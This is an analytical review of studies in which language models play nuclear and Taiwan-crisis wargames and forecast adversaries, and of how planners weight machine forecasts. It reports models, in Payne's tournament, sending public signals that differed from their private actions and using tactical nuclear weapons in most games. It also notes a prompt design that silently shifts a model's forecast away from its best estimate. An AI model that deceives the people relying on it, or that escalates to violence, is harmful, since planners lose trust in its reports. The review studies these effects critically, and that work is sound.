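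On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how well the rival's past actions had matched its announcements. It then forecast the rival's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action for that turn before choosing its own.

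The actions came from a list of 30, based on the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne assigned each action a number from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000, but the models received only the descriptions, not the numbers.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 | Formal protest |
| 40 | Large exercises and deployments |
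| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Nuclear threat against major cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The forecast error is the distance in points between the forecast action and the real one. A positive bias in the next table means rivals were more aggressive than the model predicted.

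| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Claude had the smallest average error and almost no bias. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, and Gemini too much aggression.

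The ladder's uneven spacing makes these figures hard to interpret. All 11 conventional actions, from a formal protest to all-out war, lie within 97 points of each other, but neighbouring nuclear actions can be 150 points apart. If a model forecasts a large exercise (40) and the rival launches a full-scale assault (80), the forecast is still within 50 points. If it forecasts several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and the rival chooses the next action up, a threat against cities (850), the forecast is off by 125 points.

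Payne does not compare the models with human forecasters, or with a simple rule that the rival will repeat its last move, which would be equivalent to the "no change" forecasts that are hard to beat in conflict data. But the paper's counts allow a cruder comparison. At least 268 of the roughly 650 moves were at the nuclear level (125 or above), and no model chose an action below 0. A forecast of "limited military probing" (50) on every turn would therefore have come within 50 points on about 52% to 59% of moves, while missing every nuclear one. The three models together came within 50 points on about 59%. They may have predicted nuclear moves much better than the constant forecast would, but their share within 50 points is not evidence of skill.

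Using the rival's public signals as predictions would have worked better by the same measure, since about 67% of actions were within 50 points of the signal. The models couldn't do this because they saw each signal only after the turn was over.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because they faced different opponents and different crises. Gemini played 10 of its 14 games against a deadline, while Claude played only 6. GPT-5.2 made 80 of its forecasts in a single 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went above 125. It had few chances to underestimate its rival badly in that game, so its average probably makes it look more accurate than it is.

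Some large errors may also have been unavoidable. Payne added random accidents that replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, without telling the other side. There were 46 accidents, compared with about 57 forecasts that were at least 200 points too low. Payne does not say whether accidental moves count as forecast errors.

Payne recorded the models' confidence but does not report whether high-confidence forecasts were right more often than low-confidence ones. Other researchers could check this, since the full results are online. They could not test calibration, because that requires numerical probabilities and the models' confidence was recorded as labels such as "high" and "medium".

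### How a record of restraint misled rivals

The most damaging forecasts came in games with a deadline. Payne attributes the average errors above to open-ended games in the main text but to the whole tournament in the appendix. The number of forecasts fits the whole tournament, so the paper provides examples from deadline games but no separate accuracy figures for them.

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its most aggressive action in a typical game rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons (175 on the escalation scale) without a deadline to 900 with one, which is between a threat against cities and final preparations for a strategic strike.

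In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat (350) on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault (80). Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 habitually threatened more than it carried out, and predicted that it would choose all-out conventional war (100) on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which an accident turned into a full nuclear attack.

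In another game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear test or demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened cities (850) and won. The forecast was 600 points too low and lost Claude the game, but it adds only about 3 points to Claude's average error over 190 or so forecasts, so a planner comparing models on that average would hardly notice it.

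The models often mentioned the danger but still forecast restraint. Before a third defeat, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat. A forecast of a single action cannot express such doubts. If Gemini had given probabilities, for example 60% for a threat and 25% for a strike, a planner would have seen the risk.

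The rules also helped predict the rival's behavior in a way that its record did not. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, so a player who was behind had little reason for restraint on the last turns. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". A forecaster who considered what GPT-5.2 stood to lose, as well as its past actions, would probably have expected more aggression. Planners can similarly ask whether the conditions in which an opponent showed restraint still hold.

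Payne's experiment does not isolate the effect of the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more extreme stakes. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, a defeated player's political system would be destroyed. Either condition could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even without a time limit.

Rivals misread Claude in a different way. Its actions matched its signals on 84% of low-level moves, but on moves between 200 and 500 points it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. Its overall record of matching its signals was therefore a poor guide to its high-stakes moves. According to Payne, opponents failed to adapt, even though each player could see its rival's signals and actions for the previous five turns.

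### Forecasting people

A language model may be easier or harder to predict than a person, so tests with human players are a useful check. Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann, in *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, used three standard laboratory games in which players exchange messages before choosing what to do. GPT-5 and human forecasters, who had an incentive to be accurate, read the messages and predicted the players' choices, and GPT-5 was consistently more accurate.

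However, almost all of GPT-5's lead over the human forecasters came from recognising players who would cooperate. Both struggled to predict defection, in which a player acts against the other's interests for personal gain. In an invented example, 70 of 100 players cooperate and 30 defect. Human forecasters identify 45 of the cooperators and 12 of the defectors, so they are right 57% of the time. A model that identifies 63 cooperators and the same 12 defectors is right 75% of the time, but is no better at predicting defection. GPT-5 also did best when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages, which is the situation least like a conflict with an adversary.

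*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well players detect an opponent's habits. It used existing data on 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, then played the same bots under similar instructions, 20 times each.

Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's previous move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and exploited them. A player who worked out a bot's rule could win most rounds. The strongest models won more often than people did and beat more complicated bots.

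To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. They used it to search for short programs that predict a player's next move. The programs that predicted people and Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned from past rewards and tracked the opponent's habits, but the program for Gemini tracked those habits in more detail. A program can predict a player well without working the way the player does, so more detailed tracking is only a plausible explanation for Gemini's success.

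The study is good evidence that models can spot regularities in an opponent's behaviour, but the bots made this easier than a real adversary would. Their rules never changed, and every bot had a weakness. An opponent who chose at random, as game theory recommends, would have had no pattern to detect. The models also didn't have to state probabilities, so a high win rate is only indirect evidence of good forecasting.

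The differences between Gemini and people also matter for a planner who wants a model to play a human opponent. A model that notices patterns people miss might forecast better but play a human less realistically.

### The wargame with 107 experts

The best-known comparison of models with experts in the same wargame dates from 2024, and its results were more mixed than later summaries suggest. Payne, for example, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

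For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 107 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence and academia, and divided them into 21 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the team recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled weapon. Before the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire caused Chinese casualties. The team then had to plan what to do next.

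GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then played the same game. In 80 games for each version of the instructions, a single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary team members and stated their choices. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 8.

"About as often" here means the difference was not statistically significant, which is a weak standard with only 21 human teams. If half the teams chose an action, the margin of error is about plus or minus 21 percentage points, so there could be large differences even where the results appear to match.

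In the first move, the models were more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire on its own, while GPT-4 used it only to select targets. But the models had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more willing to escalate in the first move, but that there was no clear pattern in the second.

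The instructions also affected the models' choices. When the models stated the team's choices without first writing a discussion, they chose less aggressive actions than when they wrote a long one, and their level of aggression was further from the experts'. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels after the researchers added the president's priorities to the instructions, even though one priority was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American lives, so GPT-3.5 may have given that more weight.

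Lamparth and colleagues then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or, in other games, as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description changed the choices significantly. The imaginary members rarely disagreed, even when the instructions called for an argument. Payne summarizes the finding about these traits as one about opponents, but the traits belonged to the American players. Both models did respond to whether China, the opponent, was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

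In the experiment, the researchers scripted China's behaviour, and the experts and models both took the American side, so it did not test whether a model could play China. Even a perfect match between models and experts would have shown only that models could imitate American national security experts.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far out of date, but newer models may still have trouble playing different personalities. In Payne's tournament, one leader was cautious and deliberate, and the other was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne reports that each model kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played, and treats this as reassurance that the Cold War setting did not determine the results. But it is a serious problem for a planner who wants to see how a particular leader might behave, because the choice of model may matter more than the description of the leader.

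### Comparing newer models with students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of American graduate students in four simulations. These were about the Middle East, the Arctic, a wildfire, and tensions between the US, China and Taiwan. Each group, usually playing one country or organisation, chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. In every simulation except the wildfire, the groups then discussed the results and chose again.

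| Model | Same choice as students, round 1 | Same choice as students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. The best models were clearly above that range in the first round, but no model was in the second.

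Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people adapt differently as a crisis becomes more complicated. A simpler possible explanation for why the models diverged from the students is that they were responding to a different first round, or to none at all. The published prompt asks a model to choose both rounds of actions for every country in a single reply, whereas the students learned what the other groups had done before choosing again.

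The same prompt also had one model play all sides, so no player had to guess what another was planning. The study is therefore a poor test of how models behave towards an adversary. The setup was still realistic in one respect, since a planner might well ask a chatbot to write out a whole crisis this way.

Models and students both chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' explanations emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and seldom the use of power against a rival. However, the most common category in GPT-4o's classification of these explanations combined de-escalation with deterrence and the balance of power, so the models may have reasoned about adversaries somewhat more than the summary suggests.

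Agreement with students is also a weak test of how well a model simulates a government. The students had read a briefing about the country they represented, but a Chinese official might have chosen differently from both the students and the models.

### What makes model players escalate

Early studies gave language models a reputation for starting wars. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models each controlled eight countries in a 14-day simulation. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and occasionally to nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but the newer models Payne tested used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. They never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even when losing.

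The rules of Payne's game may explain part of this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. A player who made a concession would therefore usually lose territory. An experienced human player might also have escalated under these rules, but Payne did not test any.

League and Dawson (2026) provide some evidence in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the players' aims affect escalation. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute and let them set their own agendas. The crisis ended without war, despite nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to war either. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

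League and Dawson offer this explanation as an alternative to the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text full of writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to settle the question. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the difference from Payne's results may have nothing to do with aims. Both explanations could also be true, since a model could have learned from its training text that a government with an ambitious aim should use threats and force to achieve it.

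Small changes to the prompt or settings can also have large effects. Elbaum and Panter tested Mistral-7B on one scenario from the 2024 experiment. They chose this small model because it had little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
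| Moderately less random output | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to write private notes on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to write private notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their results suggest that a staff can easily get less aggressive recommendations for its own side, at least from this model. But a model that recommends less escalation does not necessarily imitate an adversary more accurately. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve the escalation score, a planner can make a simulated Beijing peaceful or aggressive without learning anything new about Beijing.

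*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) changed the structure of the game instead. On each turn, two players chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for a player was attacking an opponent who did nothing, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models played each version 20 times, always against copies of themselves.

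| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of turns | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players, who know there are ten turns | 100% |
| Two players, who can send public messages | 42.5% |

The ten-turn result follows a standard argument in game theory. On the last turn, there is no future cooperation to protect, so each side should attack. Each side can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back on the ninth turn, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Three-quarters of these wars began on the first turn. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was also more aggressive when the deadline was known, but its aggression often came near the end. A planner could conclude from both studies that deadlines are dangerous, but could not tell from them when an attack would come.

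The models also differed greatly. Across all four versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-player game, but always went to war when it knew the number of turns. A model that seems peaceful in one exercise can therefore be aggressive when the rules change slightly.

### Evidence about models or about leaders

This sensitivity supports the main objection to wargames played by models, which is that they produce data about models rather than leaders. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professional wargames exist to study human decisions. A model holds no grudge against the person running the game, doesn't prefer particular players, and doesn't forget things as people do. Cohen doubts that models will ever play such games the way experts do.

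Designers can imitate some of these human features. Payne, for example, showed the models only the last five turns of their rival's behaviour, but let memories of major betrayals last longer and fade gradually. Nobody knows whether a real leader's memory would fade at the same rate, and adding more human features would require justifying more assumptions.

Running a simulated crisis many times does not show how likely each outcome would be in a real one. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate nuclear crises, running each scenario 100 times and randomly varying assumptions in each run, such as how united the alliances were and how much risk leaders would accept. This is a good way to find out which assumptions change the result. But if 30 of the 100 runs ended in nuclear war, that would not mean a real crisis had a 30% chance of doing so. That share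 would depend on the ranges the designers chose for the assumptions and on GPT-5.1's tendencies, and more runs would measure it more precisely without correcting for either.

Chupilkin accepts that the results do not directly describe how states behave, but defends such games as a way to test the logic of theories and suggest new hypotheses. The games are cheap to run, other researchers can repeat them exactly, and the players write down reasons for every move. This defence is reasonable, but when a model has learned a theory from its training text, behaviour that fits the theory is weak evidence that the theory is right. In the ten-turn games, for example, Gemini's written reasons included the standard argument by name, worked through from the last turn to the first. A result that the theory didn't predict is more useful, if researchers then look for the same pattern in history or among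 human players.

A more direct test would have models act out real disputes, as the students in Green's study did, and compare the endings with what the parties actually decided. None of the studies of model players described here made that comparison, so they provide no estimate of how often a model-played crisis ends as the real one would.

Training staff is a less demanding use, since an opponent can give people useful practice without accurately copying a particular leader. Solopova and colleagues point out that good simulations need expert organisers and trained participants, which limits how often anyone can run them. A model could let staff practise more often, but they might learn the model's habits. Officers who practised only against GPT-5.2 in open-ended games might come to expect that a rival who makes nuclear threats will back down, which is the mistake Gemini made. Organisers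 could reduce this risk by using several models, changing the opponent's aims between games, and sometimes adding a deadline.

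## What happens when forecasters are shown a machine's forecast

How far people move towards a machine's forecast varies widely between experiments. In a long tournament on geopolitical questions they moved about a seventh of the way, while in a recent experiment on city management they moved roughly half of it. Researchers often describe the move with a simple formula:

Final estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × machine's estimate

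Here a is the weight people give their own view, and 1 − a is the weight they give the advice. Someone with a = 1 ignores the machine, and someone with a = 0 copies it. The formula needs two numbers, so it cannot measure the influence of a written scenario that gives no probability.

### Eight months with and without machine forecasts

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) analysed about eight months of forecasts from SAGE, a platform built for a competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Unpaid volunteers were randomly assigned to see either a chart of past data or the same chart with a machine's forecast added. The forecast came from a standard statistical model that extends past patterns, not from a language model. It covered quantities such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won, so the questions were more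 like predicting event counts than predicting an opponent's decisions.

The volunteers who saw the machine's forecast never recorded what they had thought beforehand. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore used the other group's forecasts on the same question as a stand-in, and found that a averaged 0.86. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a blockade at 10% and then sees a model's forecast of 60%. With the same weights, the planner moves to 17%:

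0.86 × 10% + 0.14 × 60% = 17%

If everyone on a staff does this, their forecasts also become more alike. They all see the same 60%, so they differ only in their own estimates, and the formula shrinks those differences to 86% of their former size. The variance (the average squared distance from the group's mean) falls to 0.86², or about 74%, of what it was.

The variance in the tournament fell by a similar amount, from 0.073 to 0.052. The paper reports the higher figure for the group that saw the machine's forecasts, which would mean that seeing them made people disagree more. The labels must be swapped, because the paper describes the change as a decrease caused by exposure to the machine, and its formula allows only a decrease.

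The more skilled half of forecasters gave the machine's forecast about 15% of the weight, compared with 7% for the less skilled half. They were also better at recognising the questions on which the machine was outperforming people. But both groups gave its forecast more weight, by about 6 percentage points on average, when it was further in the direction they already leaned. If a group's average was 30%, for example, a machine forecast of 20% was further in that direction and one of 45% was not. A planner with the same habit would give a model's forecast the least weight when it was a warning of something unexpected.

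It isn't clear that forecasters were wrong to give the machine's forecasts little weight on average. The machine was about as accurate as they were, and Abeliuk and colleagues estimated that trusting it more would have helped on some questions and hurt on others. The researchers could not tell whether people distrusted the machine or were confident in themselves. They also warn against applying the result to machines of a different quality, and today's language models differ in quality from the machine in the study.

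### Where SAGE's advantage came from

In SAGE's 2019 season, the system beat a control group of people who had no machine forecasts. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, report Brier scores of 0.3065 for SAGE's best combined forecast and 0.3398 for the control group's, across 398 questions. (They used a version of the score on which the worst result is 2.)

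However, the machines' forecasts contributed little of this advantage directly. SAGE's winning forecast drew on the people in both groups, while the control forecast drew only on people in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the result and found that averaging all the people's forecasts by SAGE's method produced about 97% of the advantage. Adding the machines' forecasts to that average produced the rest.

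There is little sign in the averages that seeing machine forecasts improved people's own forecasts. Participants who saw them had a standardised error of 0.039, compared with 0.051 for those who saw only charts of past data, on a scale where forecasts typically varied by about 1. Machine forecasts were available for fewer than half of the questions, which would have reduced any average benefit. The best quarter of forecasters seemed to gain more.

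### An overconfident assistant that helped

A language model can discuss its forecast with the person reading it, which might make the forecast more persuasive than a line on a chart. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave each of 991 people one of three assistants and asked them to forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on 31 December 2023. Two of the assistants were GPT-4-Turbo, one instructed to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

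| Assistant | Average person's error | The same without the bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast | The same without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

In the analysis Schoenegger and colleagues planned in advance, the good assistant cut people's errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that chance could easily explain. One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result. Many people's answers were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of bitcoin, and the overconfident assistant's high forecasts happened to correct the mistake. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

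The overconfident assistant's benefit to forecasters is still surprising, given that its advice was so poor. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder, but Xu and colleagues point out that the trial does not isolate the cause. A simpler explanation is that many participants had no idea how large the quantities were. The assistant's forecast of the number of flights was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the control group. Advice that is 46% off is very useful to someone who might otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. A planner choosing a probability between 0% and 100% has less to gain from this kind of help.

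The trial also had no group working without an assistant, so it cannot show whether people would have done better alone. GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, and a better model could help more.

Schoenegger and colleagues worried that shared advice would make people's forecasts too similar, which would weaken the group. They tested this by measuring the accuracy of each group's median forecast, and concluded that the results were too mixed to show harm or benefit. But the last column of the table gives some reason for concern. When the bitcoin question is left out, the overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the error of their median forecast. This comparison covers only five questions, and the researchers chose it after seeing the data, so it needs repeating.

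Such a result is quite possible in theory. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out the standard identity for squared errors:

Error of the group's average = average individual error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose the true chance of a blockade is 10%. Half of a staff forecast 0% and the other half 20%, so each planner's squared error is 0.01, but their average forecast is right. They then see a model's forecast of 30% and give it 14% of the weight, which moves their forecasts to about 4% and 21% and the average to about 13%. The planners' average squared error falls to 0.0082. The variance of their forecasts falls further, from 0.01 to 0.0074, so the squared error of the staff's average forecast rises from 0 to 0.0008. Seeing the model's forecast would therefore improve the advice a commander gets from a single planner, on average,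 but make the average of the whole staff's forecasts less accurate.

### Whether another model is a second opinion

Asking several models instead of one may not give a staff independent forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle. All three overstated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

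The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors is poor evidence that they make the same mistakes. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model, which alone produces a high correlation. If half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters independently pick random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. The models' shared bias towards "yes" is better evidence, and it matters for warning because most questions about an attack ask whether it will happen.

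Newer models have replaced all three. Aitchison and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4 and a smaller model with extra training in forecasting, using 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They compared the forecasts with each other, which avoids the problem of the shared outcome. GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi gave very similar answers, while Grok and the smaller model differed more.

Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best combination of five forecasts, allowing up to three from the same model. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, replacing Grok lowered the best combination's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok was third in accuracy on its own. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other models' forecasts contained almost the same information. The exact figures are uncertain, since the researchers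 chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested a larger group of 15 models without web search, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A method that learned from earlier questions how to weight each model scored 0.241, barely better than the 0.249 for always stating the base rate. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and its weights were almost unrelated to each model's own accuracy. Systems with search should do better, but agreement among several chatbots gives a planner much less confirmation than the number of chatbots suggests.

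### Whether human forecasts have drifted towards the models

If forecasters consult models often enough, the crowd's forecasts should start to resemble the models'. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but this could have happened because both were closer to the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

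This is weak evidence against drift. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, a test of this size would have detected it only 23% of the time. If half the forecasters had consulted a model and given its forecast the 14% weight from the SAGE tournament, the crowd's average would have moved 7% of the way toward the model's forecast, which is within the confidence interval.

The timing is a bigger problem, because Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023, but collected the models' forecasts in 2025. Nobody could have consulted those models in early 2023. Spiro also found no fall in the variance of the crowd's forecasts, but calculated it across different questions, so the result could not show whether people in the crowd had begun to agree more. A useful test today would follow individual forecasters and record when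 they consulted a model.

### When following advice is anchoring

In the classic anchoring experiment, people watched a rigged wheel stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the answer, so any influence it had was a mistake.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that researchers often use "anchoring" for something quite different, because an AI's forecast usually does contain information. His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that an AI adviser was 85% accurate, but it was right only 58% of the time in the test, partly because the researchers had deliberately reversed some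 of its answers. Participants with 25 seconds to decide rejected the reversed answers more often than those with 10 seconds, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign that more time reduces anchoring.

Collins replies that it is reasonable to trust an adviser after being told it is 85% accurate and seeing it perform that well in practice. He also points out that in the study's second experiment, whatever made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, so their overall accuracy barely changed. He is right that the study doesn't show irrational behaviour, but reasonable trust in a false claim can still harm people, and a planning staff could easily make such a claim by accident. If the staff tells officers that a model matches superforecasters and then asks the model about a blockade, the officers will rely on a score that mostly reflects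 other kinds of question.

How far a planner should move depends on how large the two sides' errors are and whether they share them. If the errors are independent and neither side is biased, the best weight is:

Weight on the machine = planner's squared error / (planner's squared error + machine's squared error)

Two equally accurate forecasters should therefore give their two forecasts equal weight. If their errors are independent, giving the machine's forecast a weight of 14% is right only when its squared error is about six times the planner's. But the best weight also depends on how much their errors overlap. If the machine's typical error is 20% larger than the planner's, the best weight for its forecast is 41% when their errors are independent and 8% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The SAGE volunteers may have had good reason to discount the machine's forecast, because it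 extended a chart they could already see.

A source that agrees with what someone already knows is more likely to be a good one, so a planner who gives extra weight to a model that agrees with them isn't always biased. But the agreement is hard to interpret, because the two may have learned from the same material. On geopolitical questions that resolved before ChatGPT was released, Spiro found that people overstated the chance of "yes" by about 7 percentage points, and so did the models. The model may also have copied human forecasts, as Paleka and colleagues warn, and a planner who had also read those forecasts would be counting them twice.

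Collins thinks too little trust is the more common problem. He cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The finding is less helpful for forecasting an adversary's decisions, because nobody has yet measured whether people or models predict those decisions better.

### Recording an estimate first

Having planners write down their own forecast before they see the machine's, a common proposal, does not stop them from changing it afterward. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played a city manager and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They recorded an estimate, saw a number from an adviser and then gave a final answer. The researchers had written all the advice in advance but described it as coming from the city's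 AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

Fitting one weight to all the players' answers gave 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the expert. Calculating a weight for each answer and then averaging gave only 0.38 to 0.44, mainly because the first method gives more influence to cases where the player and the adviser were far apart. The differences between the advisers were well within the margin of error. Applied to the planner who starts at 10% and sees 60%, the results are very different from SAGE's:

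| Weight on the machine | Planner's new estimate | Share of the variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (SAGE) | 17% | 74% |
| 0.41 (personal AI, average of individual weights) | 30.5% | 35% |
| 0.55 (personal AI, one weight for all) | 37.5% | 20% |

Players of the city game knew little about the tasks and soon saw that the advice was helping, so they had more reason to follow it than the SAGE volunteers did. The last column also assumes that everyone gives the machine's forecast the same weight. If one planner at 10% ignores the model and another copies its 60%, the gap between their forecasts grows.

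The city game cannot show how far people would have moved if they had seen the advice straight away, because everyone estimated first. The SAGE tournament and the trial with 991 people cannot show this either. Rastogi and colleagues varied how long people had to decide, but not when the advice appeared. So none of these studies directly measures how much the machine's influence falls when people record their own estimate first or see the machine's later.

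Making advice harder to get reduces how often people see it. In another part of the city game, players had to type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They succeeded in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 30% when it had ten. Tiredness could explain some of the drop, since the longer codes always came later. An obstacle like this keeps out good forecasts as well as bad ones.

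A more selective approach is to judge each case without the AI and consult it only when unsure. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, simulated this for doctors looking for cancer and found that it improved decisions while limiting the blame for errors the AI caused. Blame matters because it can lead an organisation to abandon a useful tool. In one of their illustrations, an AI more than doubles the benefit from correct diagnoses, but the hospital is still worse off overall because reviewers are far more likely to notice when the AI led a doctor to miss a cancer than when it led a doctor to find one. These results depend on numbers that Lehner and Yeo assumed.

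This approach relies on people knowing when they are unsure, so officials as overconfident as those in Friedman's study would skip the AI on many of the questions where they most needed another view.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts that tell a model to predict whether people's forecasts will be too high or too low, and to shift its own forecast in the opposite direction. This might improve the average of the human and machine forecasts, but a planner who didn't know about the adjustment would mistake the shifted forecast for the model's best estimate.

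Recording first estimates is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the machine's influence, because it preserves the staff's original disagreement and shows how far each person's estimate moved. Once enough questions have resolved, the staff can also use the records to work out whether its planners should have moved more or less.

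## Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Experiments have found less automation bias among soldiers and officer cadets than many critics of military AI expected. American cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age, and Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from a machine than when it came from human officers. But the participants were identifying aircraft and approving targets, which are very different tasks from judging what an opponent will do.

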